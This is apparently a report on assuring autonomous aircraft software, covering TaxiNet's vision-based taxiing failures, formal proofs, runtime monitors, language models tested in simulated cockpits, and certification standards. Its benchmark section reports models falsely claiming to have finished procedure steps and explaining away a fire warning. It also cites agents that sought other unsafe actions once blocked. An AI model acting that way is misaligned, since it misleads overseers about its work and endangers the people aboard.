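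The afternoon failures were harder to explain. TaxiNet did badly at 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness wasn't the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers noticed in the images that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why TaxiNet did better at 2 pm under dark clouds than in sunshine.

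They tested this by repeating the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This test is only possible in a simulator, because shadows on a real airfield can't be removed while keeping the sunlight.

(The researchers had also expected tyre marks on the runway to matter, and wrote software to add them to the images. The marks made almost no difference.)

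Finally, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the failed simulations. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network, not the steering controller, had caused these failures.

### Better images, better steering

The researchers then retrained the network on new images from the Scenic program, keeping the number of images the same:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
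|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Spreading the images evenly barely changed how often the aircraft met the requirement, but it cut departures from the runway by a factor of six. With the network trained on extra images of the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, though it still strayed several metres from the centreline. That network did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

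Training a network on more images of a situation where it is known to fail can make it perform worse. When the researchers further trained the random-image network on more images of the crossing, its share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. Using the same number of extra general images instead raised the share to 85%.

The retraining probably helped somewhat less than the table suggests, because the new networks were trained on data from the same Scenic program that generated the tests, or a close variant of it, and all the runs took place on one simulated runway. Snow or another airport would have been a harder test. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate isn't good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype never intended for deployment.

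More runs could find more failures, but showing that failures are rare takes many runs. If a regulator accepted one departure from the runway per million runs, a team would need about three million runs without a departure to show with 95% confidence that the system met that limit. At 30 seconds each, those runs would take almost three years of simulated taxiing. The result would still cover only the conditions in the Scenic program.

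### A proof with an artificial camera

A proof about TaxiNet has to cover every image the camera might take, but nobody can write a formula that describes all those images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network, a generator, which draws a runway image for any given cross-track error and heading error. Two more inputs vary other features of the image, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

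They joined the generator to the small network that reads 8-by-16 images. The combined network takes in four numbers instead of an image, which is few enough for existing verification tools. The proof then works like this:

1. Divide all positions within 11 metres of the centreline, and all headings within 30 degrees of it, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that the system could command, whatever image the generator draws there.
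3. Work out which cells the aircraft could move into next.
4. Repeat, and see whether it could ever reach a cell beyond the runway's edge.

The simulated aircraft was a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s (about 10 knots) on a runway 20 metres wide. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it is guaranteed to stay on the runway. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft's possible states shrink within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stay there.

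The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. An aircraft 9 metres from the centreline and pointing 30 degrees outwards moves sideways at 2.5 m/s and crosses the edge in 0.4 seconds whatever the controller does, so the inconclusive result is hardly a weakness of the method.

The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover the dim mornings on which Boeing's network failed. The researchers also measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training image, which can reveal gaps in what it learned from those images but not airfield conditions that were missing from them.

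Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened the proof for the same system. The original method rounds up to whole cells after every step, so the rounding accumulates, and it ignores the link between where the aircraft is and how it steers. By keeping that link and analysing two steps at a time, Cai and colleagues shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240. The removed cells cover states that the aircraft could never reach. They add that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

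The newest work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), improves the generator. They point out that the older generator's extra inputs have no direct physical meaning. Katz and colleagues let these inputs range from −0.8 to 0.8, which nobody can translate into a range of weather. The new model varies its images only through physical quantities, such as lighting, so researchers could state which conditions a proof covers. It also generates runway images more accurately, scoring 0.904 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.849 for the older generator of almost the same size.

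Akinwande and colleagues used their models in proofs about a car's emergency braking. They have not repeated the taxi proof because Cai and colleagues had already verified that system. Their images are simulated too, and no formal guarantee connects their models to a real camera.

### Counting the network's mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided images altogether. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions, and they counted what the full-size network reported for each. For heading, the results were:

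| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for cross-track error, with five bands from far left to far right, and gave both tables to PRISM with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. The size of the network doesn't matter because the model uses the tables in its place.

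PRISM calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turns more than 35 degrees. One way to leave takes only three misreadings:

| Where the aircraft really is | What the network reports | What happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, pointing straight | Centred, pointing left | It turns right | 25.6% |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Centred, pointing straight | It carries on | 12.8% |
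| Far right, pointing right | Centred, pointing straight | It leaves the taxiway | 9.0% |

Multiplying the three gives about 0.3%, or one in 340. (This is a hand calculation from the published model. PRISM adds up every such path, over as many steps as the user asks for, and needs less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.)

The model assumes that each reading is independent of the others, which may be its weakest point. If the network reads "left" 30.4% of the time when the aircraft is pointing straight, four such misreadings in a row should happen less than 1% of the time. But if a shadow causes the first misreading, the same shadow will be in the next three images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two related assumptions, that the conditions don't change over time and that the images represent those conditions fairly.

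The percentages are also estimates from limited data, with only 398 images for the far-left position. The researchers used another tool to calculate the uncertainty in the final answer, but couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours.

Two years later, Watson and colleagues split the Boeing images into bright and dark. The network got the heading band right in 91% of the bright images and only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of straying too far over 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight:

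| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images mixed together | 30.7% |

The mixed figure, which corresponds to the earlier approach, is ten times the true figure for a bright day and a little over half the true figure for the dark. An operator who saw only the mixed figure might scrap the system, even though restricting it to good light would remove most of the risk. Even so, a 3% chance of failure in 40 steps is far too high for an aircraft.

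### Where the guarantees stand

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assumed that the network's estimates could be wrong by any amount up to a fixed bound, at every moment and in whichever direction does the most harm. They then calculated every starting state from which such errors could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

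An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing along it, stays on the runway as long as the errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of those in simulated test images. The original controller fails when the bounds are widened to cover 99.7%. The calculation takes two seconds or less on a graphics processor, so the researchers could try many controller settings. They found some that were safe with the wider bounds.

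The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 310. A single bad image probably won't send the aircraft off the runway, because the worst case requires errors that keep pushing it the same way. But a shadow or a missing centreline could cause such errors, and the proof doesn't cover a run where the errors exceed the bounds.

As of late 2026, the strongest results for taxiing are these:

| Study | Guarantee | Condition |
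|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | From a wide range of starts, the aircraft settles near the centre of the runway | The camera produces only images that the generator can draw |
| Lin and colleagues | From a centred start, the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds | The network's errors stay within the bounds |
| Watson and colleagues | The chance of failure over 40 steps is at most 3% | The light is bright, and Boeing's images are representative |

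The result from Lin and colleagues looks like the most useful evidence for a regulator, because engineers can measure the network's errors on new images from a real aircraft and see whether the bounds still hold. The proof by Cai and colleagues covers more starting positions and has no time limit, but its condition is much harder to check. None of the three results proves Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

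### When the estimate can't be trusted

A monitor can check the network while the aircraft is taxiing and take over when the network's estimates look unreliable. Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers such a pattern, the system discards the image and takes another. After a set number of consecutive rejections, it stops using the camera and enters a fail-safe state, which could mean slowing down and alerting an operator.

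In Boeing's set, 82.1% of the images passed the check. The network got the heading band right for 76% of those, a modest improvement on 70% for all the images. Based on the published counts, about two thirds of the images it got wrong still passed.

The researchers calculated that the aircraft would very rarely have to give up, but here too the model treats each image as independent of the others. With a 17.9% chance of rejecting each image, three rejections in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time. On a real taxiway, low sun that spoils one image will usually spoil the next, so the aircraft would probably give up more often than the model predicts.

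Păsăreanu and colleagues also built a monitor from the safe estimates they had calculated for the contract approach. It checks the network's sequence of estimates and doesn't need to examine how the network produces them.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a detector checks each image and slows the aircraft when it predicts a failure. In two simulated examples, one involving the runway markings, TaxiNet alone steered the aircraft off the runway, but with the detector the aircraft slowed down and stayed on. The check reduced the system's rate from 33 cycles per second to 25. Another version, which switches to GPS, greatly reduced the number of states that led to failure.

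*GUARDIAN* (2026) uses a filter that keeps the aircraft moving but corrects its steering. The filter calculates the range of positions where the aircraft could be, allowing for errors in the estimate, and changes the steering command if necessary to keep the aircraft on the runway. In a simulated test with images altered to mislead the network, the aircraft ran off the runway without the filter and stayed on with it. The filter took 0.032 seconds per step.

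Stopping is the simplest response, but TaxiNet did worst where two runways cross, so even a monitor that worked perfectly might stop the aircraft in the middle of the crossing. The monitor would have to send a signal to the decision logic, which could then warn the tower or request a tow.

### A wet runway at 25 knots

Monitors and backups can also get weaker after an aircraft enters service. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) studies this with a camera-based taxiing system on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility, at 25 knots. Dynamic assurance means using data collected in operation to keep checking that the risk is at or below the level a regulator approved.

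The example has five safeguards against running off the side of the runway. Run-time monitoring, a backup controller, redundant equipment and switching off the camera-based estimate are meant to keep the aircraft near the centreline. The fifth is emergency braking, which is used if the aircraft still strays too far.

Now suppose the airport wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway, so the operator lets the system rely on the camera for longer before switching it off. Denney and Pai work through the effect with invented numbers:

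| | Approved | After 10 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the camera-based estimate works | 24 of 32 tests (75%) | 30 of 42 (71%) |
| Runway markings are obscured | 5% of taxis | 6.7% |
| Aircraft runs off the side | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The switch failed in 4 of the 10 taxis. When the method adds these results to the earlier tests, the risk is 1.49 times the approved level, although it still falls in the category "low". If the operator also delays the emergency braking, the risk rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. The risk can rise this much before any aircraft has left the runway, so everyone involved could believe that the changes were harmless. Denney and Pai call this practical drift.

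(The approved figure is already above the paper's example target, which works out at one overrun per 100,000 taxis in these conditions. The table demonstrates the arithmetic and shouldn't be read as an estimate for a real aircraft.)

Adding old tests to new results may hide some of the change. The 32 tests measured a system that switched the camera off promptly, and the operator has since altered it. The 10 taxis alone give a success rate of 60%, compared with 71% when the old tests are included. With so few taxis this could be bad luck, but it seems risky to use tests of the old system as evidence for the new one. Denney and Pai suggest allowing at most two failures in 10 taxis, which would have caught the problem sooner because there were four.

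The stopping formula from the hold-short example shows why a delay in braking matters so much. Suppose the brakes respond one second after the aircraft strays 1.5 metres from the centreline, pointing 5 degrees outwards, and slow it by only 1 m/s² because the runway is wet. The aircraft needs 96 metres to stop and drifts another 8.3 metres sideways, ending 9.8 metres from the centreline. That is just inside the edge of a runway 20 metres wide, and one more second of delay would take the aircraft off it.

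### On the centreline without permission

An aircraft that followed the centreline perfectly would satisfy every requirement in this section, even if it rolled past a hold-short line without clearance and entered a runway where another aircraft was landing. The network's two outputs describe where the aircraft is relative to the centreline, and contain nothing about clearances, vehicles or hold-short lines. In the models that Katz, Cai and their colleagues verified, the aircraft always moves at 5 m/s and its distance along the runway is not recorded, so a requirement to stop before a line cannot be written as a property of those models.

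Decision logic like VEC123's handles the question of whether to move, but its proofs concern beliefs, and a camera would supply some of those beliefs. Suppose an agent must stop whenever it believes it is far from the centreline (the property is an illustration):

□ (B farFromCentreline → A stop)

Agent JPF could prove this by trying the agent with and without the belief. But of the 398 images that Boeing supplied from the far-left position, the network placed 152, or 38%, in the centre. In each of those cases the agent wouldn't form the belief, the property would still hold, and the aircraft would keep rolling towards the grass. Lin and colleagues show the same problem over a whole run, in which a badly tuned controller lets the aircraft drift off course while the estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

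As with VEC123, the link between fact and belief needs separate evidence, and here the measurements of the network show that it often fails.

One improvement would be to pass the monitor's warnings to the agent as a belief of their own:

□ (B estimateUnreliable → ¬A continueTaxi)

A model checker could then prove that the agent never continues to taxi after a warning, while engineers separately measure how often the monitor misses a bad estimate. The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested would have given the agent no warning for about two thirds of the wrong headings.

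## Agents tested in a simulated cockpit for take-off and emergencies

TaxiNet estimates where an aircraft is, and other software decides what the aircraft should do. Researchers have connected several kinds of decision software to simulated aircraft, including an agent that takes off by itself, a rule-based assistant that helps a pilot, and language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that work through emergency procedures. Engineers can model check hand-written rules, but so far they mostly learn what a language model will do by running it many times. The best language model tested in a simulated cockpit handled 72.6% of its emergency runs correctly.

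### A take-off that usually worked

Alexandre and Pantoja, in *Um Agente Inteligente para Simulação de Voo Usando Jason e X-Plane*, describe an agent that flies a P180 Avanti, a twin-propeller business aircraft. They wrote it in Jason, a toolkit for agents with beliefs, goals and plans, much like Gwendolen. X-Plane sends the aircraft's speed, position and altitude over a network, and a Java program turns these into beliefs. The take-off has four steps:

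1. The agent records its position, releases the brakes and accelerates.
2. It keeps its longitude constant to stay on the runway, which only works if the runway points north or south.
3. When its latitude shows that the end of the runway is near, it raises the nose to 20 degrees.
4. At 1,500 feet it levels off and switches on the autopilot.

The agent lifts off at a set place rather than at a set speed. If a weak engine left the aircraft too slow to fly at that point, an agent following the plans as described would still raise the nose. The description does not include a decision speed (V1), a rejected take-off or tower clearance.

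Alexandre and Pantoja report that the agent controlled the aircraft properly in "most" simulations, but they don't give a number. In some runs the aircraft strayed from a straight line during take-off, and in others it banked and never levelled its wings. They blame these failures on the agent's simple reasoning and X-Plane's random weather.

Those failures are useful evidence that the agent needs more information and better plans for correcting its course. The successes are much weaker evidence. Even 20 good take-offs in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven, and the take-offs all took place at one airport, because the agent must be given the location of the runway's end in advance. No run required a near-instant response, as a rejected take-off would. The failed runs also contradict Alexandre and Pantoja's claim that using the simulator guarantees that the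 agent's actions are safe in a real environment.

Model checking could have shown whether the agent always carries out its steps in the right order. It probably wouldn't have found the drift or the banking, which depend on how the aircraft moves in the wind. The agent also did its own steering, a job that VEC123's designers gave to a separate flight control system.

### An assistant that has to ask the pilot

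Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, combined simulation with proof. Their agent is a copilot for air taxis, written in Soar, a framework for building agents out of rules. Each rule proposes an action when its conditions hold. For example, one proposes the take-off action if the agent is in its take-off state, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9.

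They tested the agent in X-Plane with the AW609, an aircraft that can take off vertically, in two scenarios:

- **Unreliable sensor.** Tall buildings disturb the GPS. The agent notices that the GPS position disagrees with two other sensors, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, and warns the pilot, who agrees or disagrees.
- **Aborted landing.** The pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The agent works out routes to other sites and recommends one, and the pilot chooses.

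The agent treats a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close to that reported by at least one other sensor. If two sensors were wrong in the same way, both would therefore pass, and the agent would warn the pilot about the only correct one.

To verify the design, the researchers wrote contracts for the agent and the pilot. They proved that if both keep them, the team has certain properties, such as never switching sensors when the pilot disagrees with the warning. They then automatically translated the Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing.

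The pilot's contract requires an answer to every sensor warning. A busy pilot might answer late or not at all, and the researchers left that case to future work.

Simulation and verification together exposed nine errors:

| Where the error was | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rules | 5 | The throttle rules covered values above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle could exceed its maximum |
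| The translation to nuXmv | 2 | Some decimal numbers became whole numbers |
| The agent's requirements | 1 | Misplaced parentheses affected which sensor it recommended |
| The pilot's requirements | 1 | The pilot chose a landing site one step too late |

The translation errors may be the most worrying. One wrongly declared variable made nuXmv pass properties that should have failed. The researchers noticed such errors because some proofs succeeded immediately. Adding a few properties that should fail would be an easy way to catch them.

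The researchers also gave nuXmv a template, based on X-Plane, of how the aircraft and its sensors behave. Without this template, the checker reported failures in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a sensor error disappeared before the agent diagnosed it. The second case seems realistic for GPS among tall buildings, so a template that excludes it could hide a real problem.

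The two proofs also don't fully match. The agent's contract allows it to switch only to a reliable sensor, but the Soar agent doesn't check reliability before recommending a switch. The proof about the team therefore describes a slightly better agent than the one in the simulator. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had designed the agent and the verified model in parallel, and they recommend building the agent from the model instead.

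### Language models at the switches

Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, and pilot assistance is among the first intended uses, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes an assistant that searches manuals during an emergency. Twenty-four pilots tried it in a Learjet, but the team was still analysing the results in January 2026.

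That assistant leaves the switches to the pilot. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could operate them in virtual cockpits of a single-engine Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper PA-44. A human captain is assumed to fly the aircraft while the model reads the instruments and works the systems. The model can turn off a fuel pump, but it can't declare that a fire is out. The fire goes out only when the model has put the right controls in the positions set out in the aircraft's handbook.

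The 73 tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency. The models had to recall the procedures without a handbook or checklist, which made the test harsher than working in a real cockpit.

A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a safety rule. The rules forbid some actions throughout, such as restarting an engine after a fire, and others only in certain conditions, such as opening the cabin vents before a fire is out. A few rules require an action early on, such as setting the best glide speed after an engine failure. If the model takes a forbidden action, the simulated cockpit carries it out and records the violation without telling the model. The violation still counts if the model later undoes the action.

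Twelve models tried each task three times:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,024 | 39.0% |
| Every goal reached, but a safety rule broken | 20 | 0.8% |
| Critical goals reached, others missed | 1,068 | 40.6% |
| A critical goal missed | 516 | 19.6% |

Only the 20 runs in the second row failed solely because of the safety gate. Another 276 runs broke a safety rule, but they had also missed a goal and would have failed anyway.

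OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate, 72.6%, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. Google's gemini-3.5-flash broke a safety rule in just 0.5% of its runs, yet succeeded in only 59.4%, because it often left the procedure unfinished.

Written exam scores are poor predictors of these results. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did about as well as deepseek-v4-pro on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation, but its success rate in the simulated cockpit was 18.7%, compared with 46.1% for deepseek-v4-pro.

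No results for newer models had appeared by early December 2026, and none of the twelve models tested was from Anthropic. Models have improved quickly since the test, so 72.6% is probably below what the best ones could now achieve.

### Skipped steps and plausible reasons

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs from four of the models. In 54.4% of them, the model was inconsistent. It usually skipped, without explanation, a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency. In 39.1%, the model did something that conflicted with the handbook and gave a reason for it. Less common failures included misreading an instrument, ignoring a warning, and falsely claiming to have completed a step.

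In one run, the Cessna had an electrical fire, for which the handbook procedure includes turning off the standby battery. Deepseek-v4-pro left it on, writing that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". This small departure kept the fire burning, and the warning appeared every time the model checked. The model suggested that the warning light might just be staying on, then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the run.

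Some of these reasons sound sensible, and several models gave the same ones. When an engine caught fire in the Piper, three of the four models tried to starve the fire by closing a flap that lets air flow past the engine, but the handbook procedure is to open it.

Stronger models skip fewer steps, but they improve more slowly on tasks where a plausible reason leads to the wrong action. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on 20 such tasks, compared with 80% on 20 others that were equally hard for the weakest models. A vote among several models might catch skipped steps, but it would do little about an error that most of them share. Giving the models the handbook seems more promising.

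### Engine failures during take-off

None of the tasks involves taxiing, lining up or failed brakes. The closest are 11 tasks in which an engine fails during take-off in the Piper, and two in which the Cessna's engine fails immediately after take-off. The six models with the highest overall success rates did as follows:

| Model | Failure during take-off | Failure just after take-off | All tasks |
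|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 30 of 33 runs | 2 of 6 runs | 72.6% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 24 of 33 | 5 of 6 | 59.4% |
| qwen3.7-max | 27 of 33 | 1 of 6 | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 22 of 33 | 3 of 6 | 53.0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 19 of 33 | 1 of 6 | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23 of 33 | 3 of 6 | 45.7% |

All six agents did better on failures during take-off than on the tasks as a whole. Six runs are too few to conclude much about failures just after take-off.

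Some of the 11 Piper tasks call for abandoning the take-off and others for continuing it, but Yuan and colleagues don't report results for the two groups separately. Because the captain controls the flight path, the tasks mainly test whether the model operates the right levers and avoids mistakes such as shutting down the working engine.

The tests also leave out time pressure. The virtual cockpit changes only when the model sets a control, so the aircraft in effect waits for each response. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models tested with robots gave 0.2 to 0.4 responses per second without extended reasoning, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. An aircraft that gains four knots every second would gain 10 to 20 knots during each response. GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 13 responses per run, which at that rate would take at least half a minute, probably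 longer than a light aircraft's whole take-off roll.

Berman and colleagues also found that language models mostly failed when they moved a robot's joints directly but did much better when they gave instructions to a trained controller. This supports keeping steering and braking out of the language model. Faster software should probably handle rejected take-offs too.

Another test, *PilotBench* (2026), uses real flight data from nine phases of a circuit around an airfield. It starts with the climb after take-off and doesn't cover ground operations either.

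### Why rules can be proved and language models are sampled

A model checker can handle the Soar agent because its rules form a finite list with explicit conditions. For any combination of inputs, the tool can work out which rule applies and what happens next. A language model calculates each response from billions of numbers rather than a list of rules, using everything in the conversation so far, and nobody knows how to check every possible conversation.

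The same model can also succeed at a task in one attempt and fail it in another, as happened in 31% of the model-task pairs in AeroCopilotBench. Repeated runs can estimate how often a model fails, but they can't show that it never will. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in 2.7% of its runs.

One remedy is to have a small program check each action the language model proposes against written rules before passing it to the controls. Engineers can model check this program by assuming that the language model could send any message at any time, as Dennis and colleagues assume of the outside world. If the check shows that the program never passes on a command to enter the runway without line-up clearance, the result holds for any language model.

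He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, *Soteria*, for office work, including airline bookings. The language model writes a plan, a verifier checks it against the rules, and a monitor checks each action before it happens. Across 207 tasks and four language models, no run broke a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88% of the airline-booking tasks but only 18.6% of a set of longer computer tasks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also reports perfect rule-following with run-time checks.

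A perfect score means only that the system obeyed the rules as written. He and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules, checked them by hand, and still had to correct some after looking at the results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

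For an aircraft, a rule layer would help with some requirements much more than others (the table is an illustration):

| Requirement | What the layer could do |
|---|---|
| Never enter the runway without line-up clearance | Block the command, provided the record of the clearance is correct |
| Never open the vents during a fire | Block the command, provided the fire warning works |
| Turn off the standby battery during an electrical fire | Keep the procedure open until the battery is off, but not ensure that the model turns it off in time |
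| Abandon the take-off if an engine fails well below V1 | Nothing by blocking alone, because something has to close the throttles |

Of the 1,604 failed runs in the cockpit tests, 1,584 missed a goal, which is the kind of failure in the last two rows. Blocking forbidden actions doesn't carry out missing ones, though it might help indirectly if the layer gave the model the reason for blocking an action. Soteria goes further by directing the model back to the verified plan.

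Blocking an unsafe action can also lead an agent to try a different unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service-style tasks in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

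In the brake failure during line-up, a layer that only blocks actions would be no more useful than Arkin's ethical governor. It would need a ranking of harms like Ethan's to pick a direction, and the written ranking rather than the language model would then determine that direction.

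## What aviation regulators would accept as evidence

For a manned aircraft, a regulator collects evidence about the machine and about the person flying it. The manufacturer shows that the design complies with the rules and receives a type certificate, while the pilot passes exams and flight tests and receives a licence. For a rejected take-off, the manufacturer calculates V1 and shows that the brakes can stop the aircraft, and an examiner checks that the pilot closes the throttles in time. If software closes the throttles, no pilot is tested on that decision, so the manufacturer has to convince the regulator that the software will decide correctly.

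Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment. A correct proof can therefore do very little to help win certification if the regulator has no accepted way of using it. Regulators have an accepted way of using proofs for conventional software, but the European rules and the main industry standard for software that learns from data were still drafts in early December 2026.

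### DO-178C and what a proof can earn

The established software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show compliance. Developers first work out the worst thing a software failure could cause, which sets the level of rigour:

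| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | Every condition has changed a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Every decision has gone both ways |
| C | Major, such as a large extra workload for the crew | Every statement has run |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
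| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

Software that could put an aircraft on an occupied runway would probably be level A, unless something independent could stop it.

The correct version of the toy line-up program from the first section requires clearance, a clear runway and working brakes. Four tests satisfy the level A measure for it, one with all three conditions met and one with each missing in turn. The faulty version never checks the brakes, so three tests with working brakes satisfy the measure and miss the fault. DO-178C guards against this by having developers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much code the tests exercised. That works if somebody wrote down the requirement about brakes, but nobody had written the one that would have stopped Global Hawk.

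DO-333, the formal-methods supplement, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs, on three main conditions:

- The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it is false.
- The developers must state and justify their assumptions.
- If they rely on a tool's output without checking it some other way, they must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for that job.

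Airbus had already done something similar on the A380, where it used proofs instead of tests for some small units of flight software. But a proof doesn't replace everything. For the rule that an aircraft never enters a runway without clearance, the division might look like this (the table is an illustration):

| What the developer must show | Could a proof replace tests or reviews? |
|---|---|
| The requirements don't contradict each other | Yes |
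| The source code obeys the rule for every input | Yes, if the environment model leaves nothing out |
| The compiled program behaves like the source code | Sometimes, with a separate argument |
| The program runs in time on the aircraft's computer | Not fully, because some tests on the real hardware remain |
| The rule matches what the regulation intended | No, people have to review it |

To earn this credit for an agent checked with Agent JPF, developers would also have to rule out violations between the tool's checks, which usually come once per reasoning cycle, and show that the Java interpreter on the aircraft behaves like the one they checked. Neither task seems impossible, but a research result like the one for VEC123 is only the start of a certification case.

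Simulation is easier to use as evidence because developers can run DO-178C tests on a simulated computer or in simulated surroundings. They then have to consider which errors they might miss because the simulation differs from the real aircraft. For instance, if a simulator never sends the software late or garbled messages, its results are poor evidence that the software handles clearances correctly.

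### Neural networks don't fit the standard

DO-178C depends on developers tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the numbers inside a neural network can't be traced this way because they come from training data. Coverage measures also stop working, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100%. TaxiNet could have reached full coverage with a single picture taken at noon and still steered the aircraft off the runway on a dim morning.

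The European regulator, EASA, is writing general rules first, while the American regulator, the FAA, is working through individual applications and expects broader standards to follow.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA (2026) divides aviation AI into four levels according to what is left for people to do. The taxiing examples here are illustrations:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
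| 0 | Analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting recordings of past taxi runs |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggesting a taxi route |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Taxiing while a pilot monitors it |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention at the time | Choosing a direction after a brake failure with nobody supervising |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it sets general standards for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses or a second proposal, which would apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

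Level 3 appears in a separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. The document also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A concept paper is guidance, not law, so Europe had no finished AI rules for unmanned aircraft that make their own decisions.

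Those rules may not apply to an agent with hand-written plans. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the concept paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA separates symbolic AI from traditional programs, whose rules developers write into the code and can trace. By that test, an agent that only matches beliefs to plans looks like traditional software, which would make DO-178C the natural route. Ethan is harder to classify because it also ranks options from a planner. A developer would want to settle this with EASA early, since the answer changes most of the evidence needed.

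Aviation's high safety standards may favour knowledge-based agents. EASA observed in its 2024 concept paper that these standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods.

EASA asks applicants whether their validation evidence, from simulation or other testing, covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how it connects to the safety assessment, and whether the data were representative. Applicants also have to describe the operating conditions the system is meant for. An applicant who tested a taxiing network only on dry runways with clear markings would have trouble showing that the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

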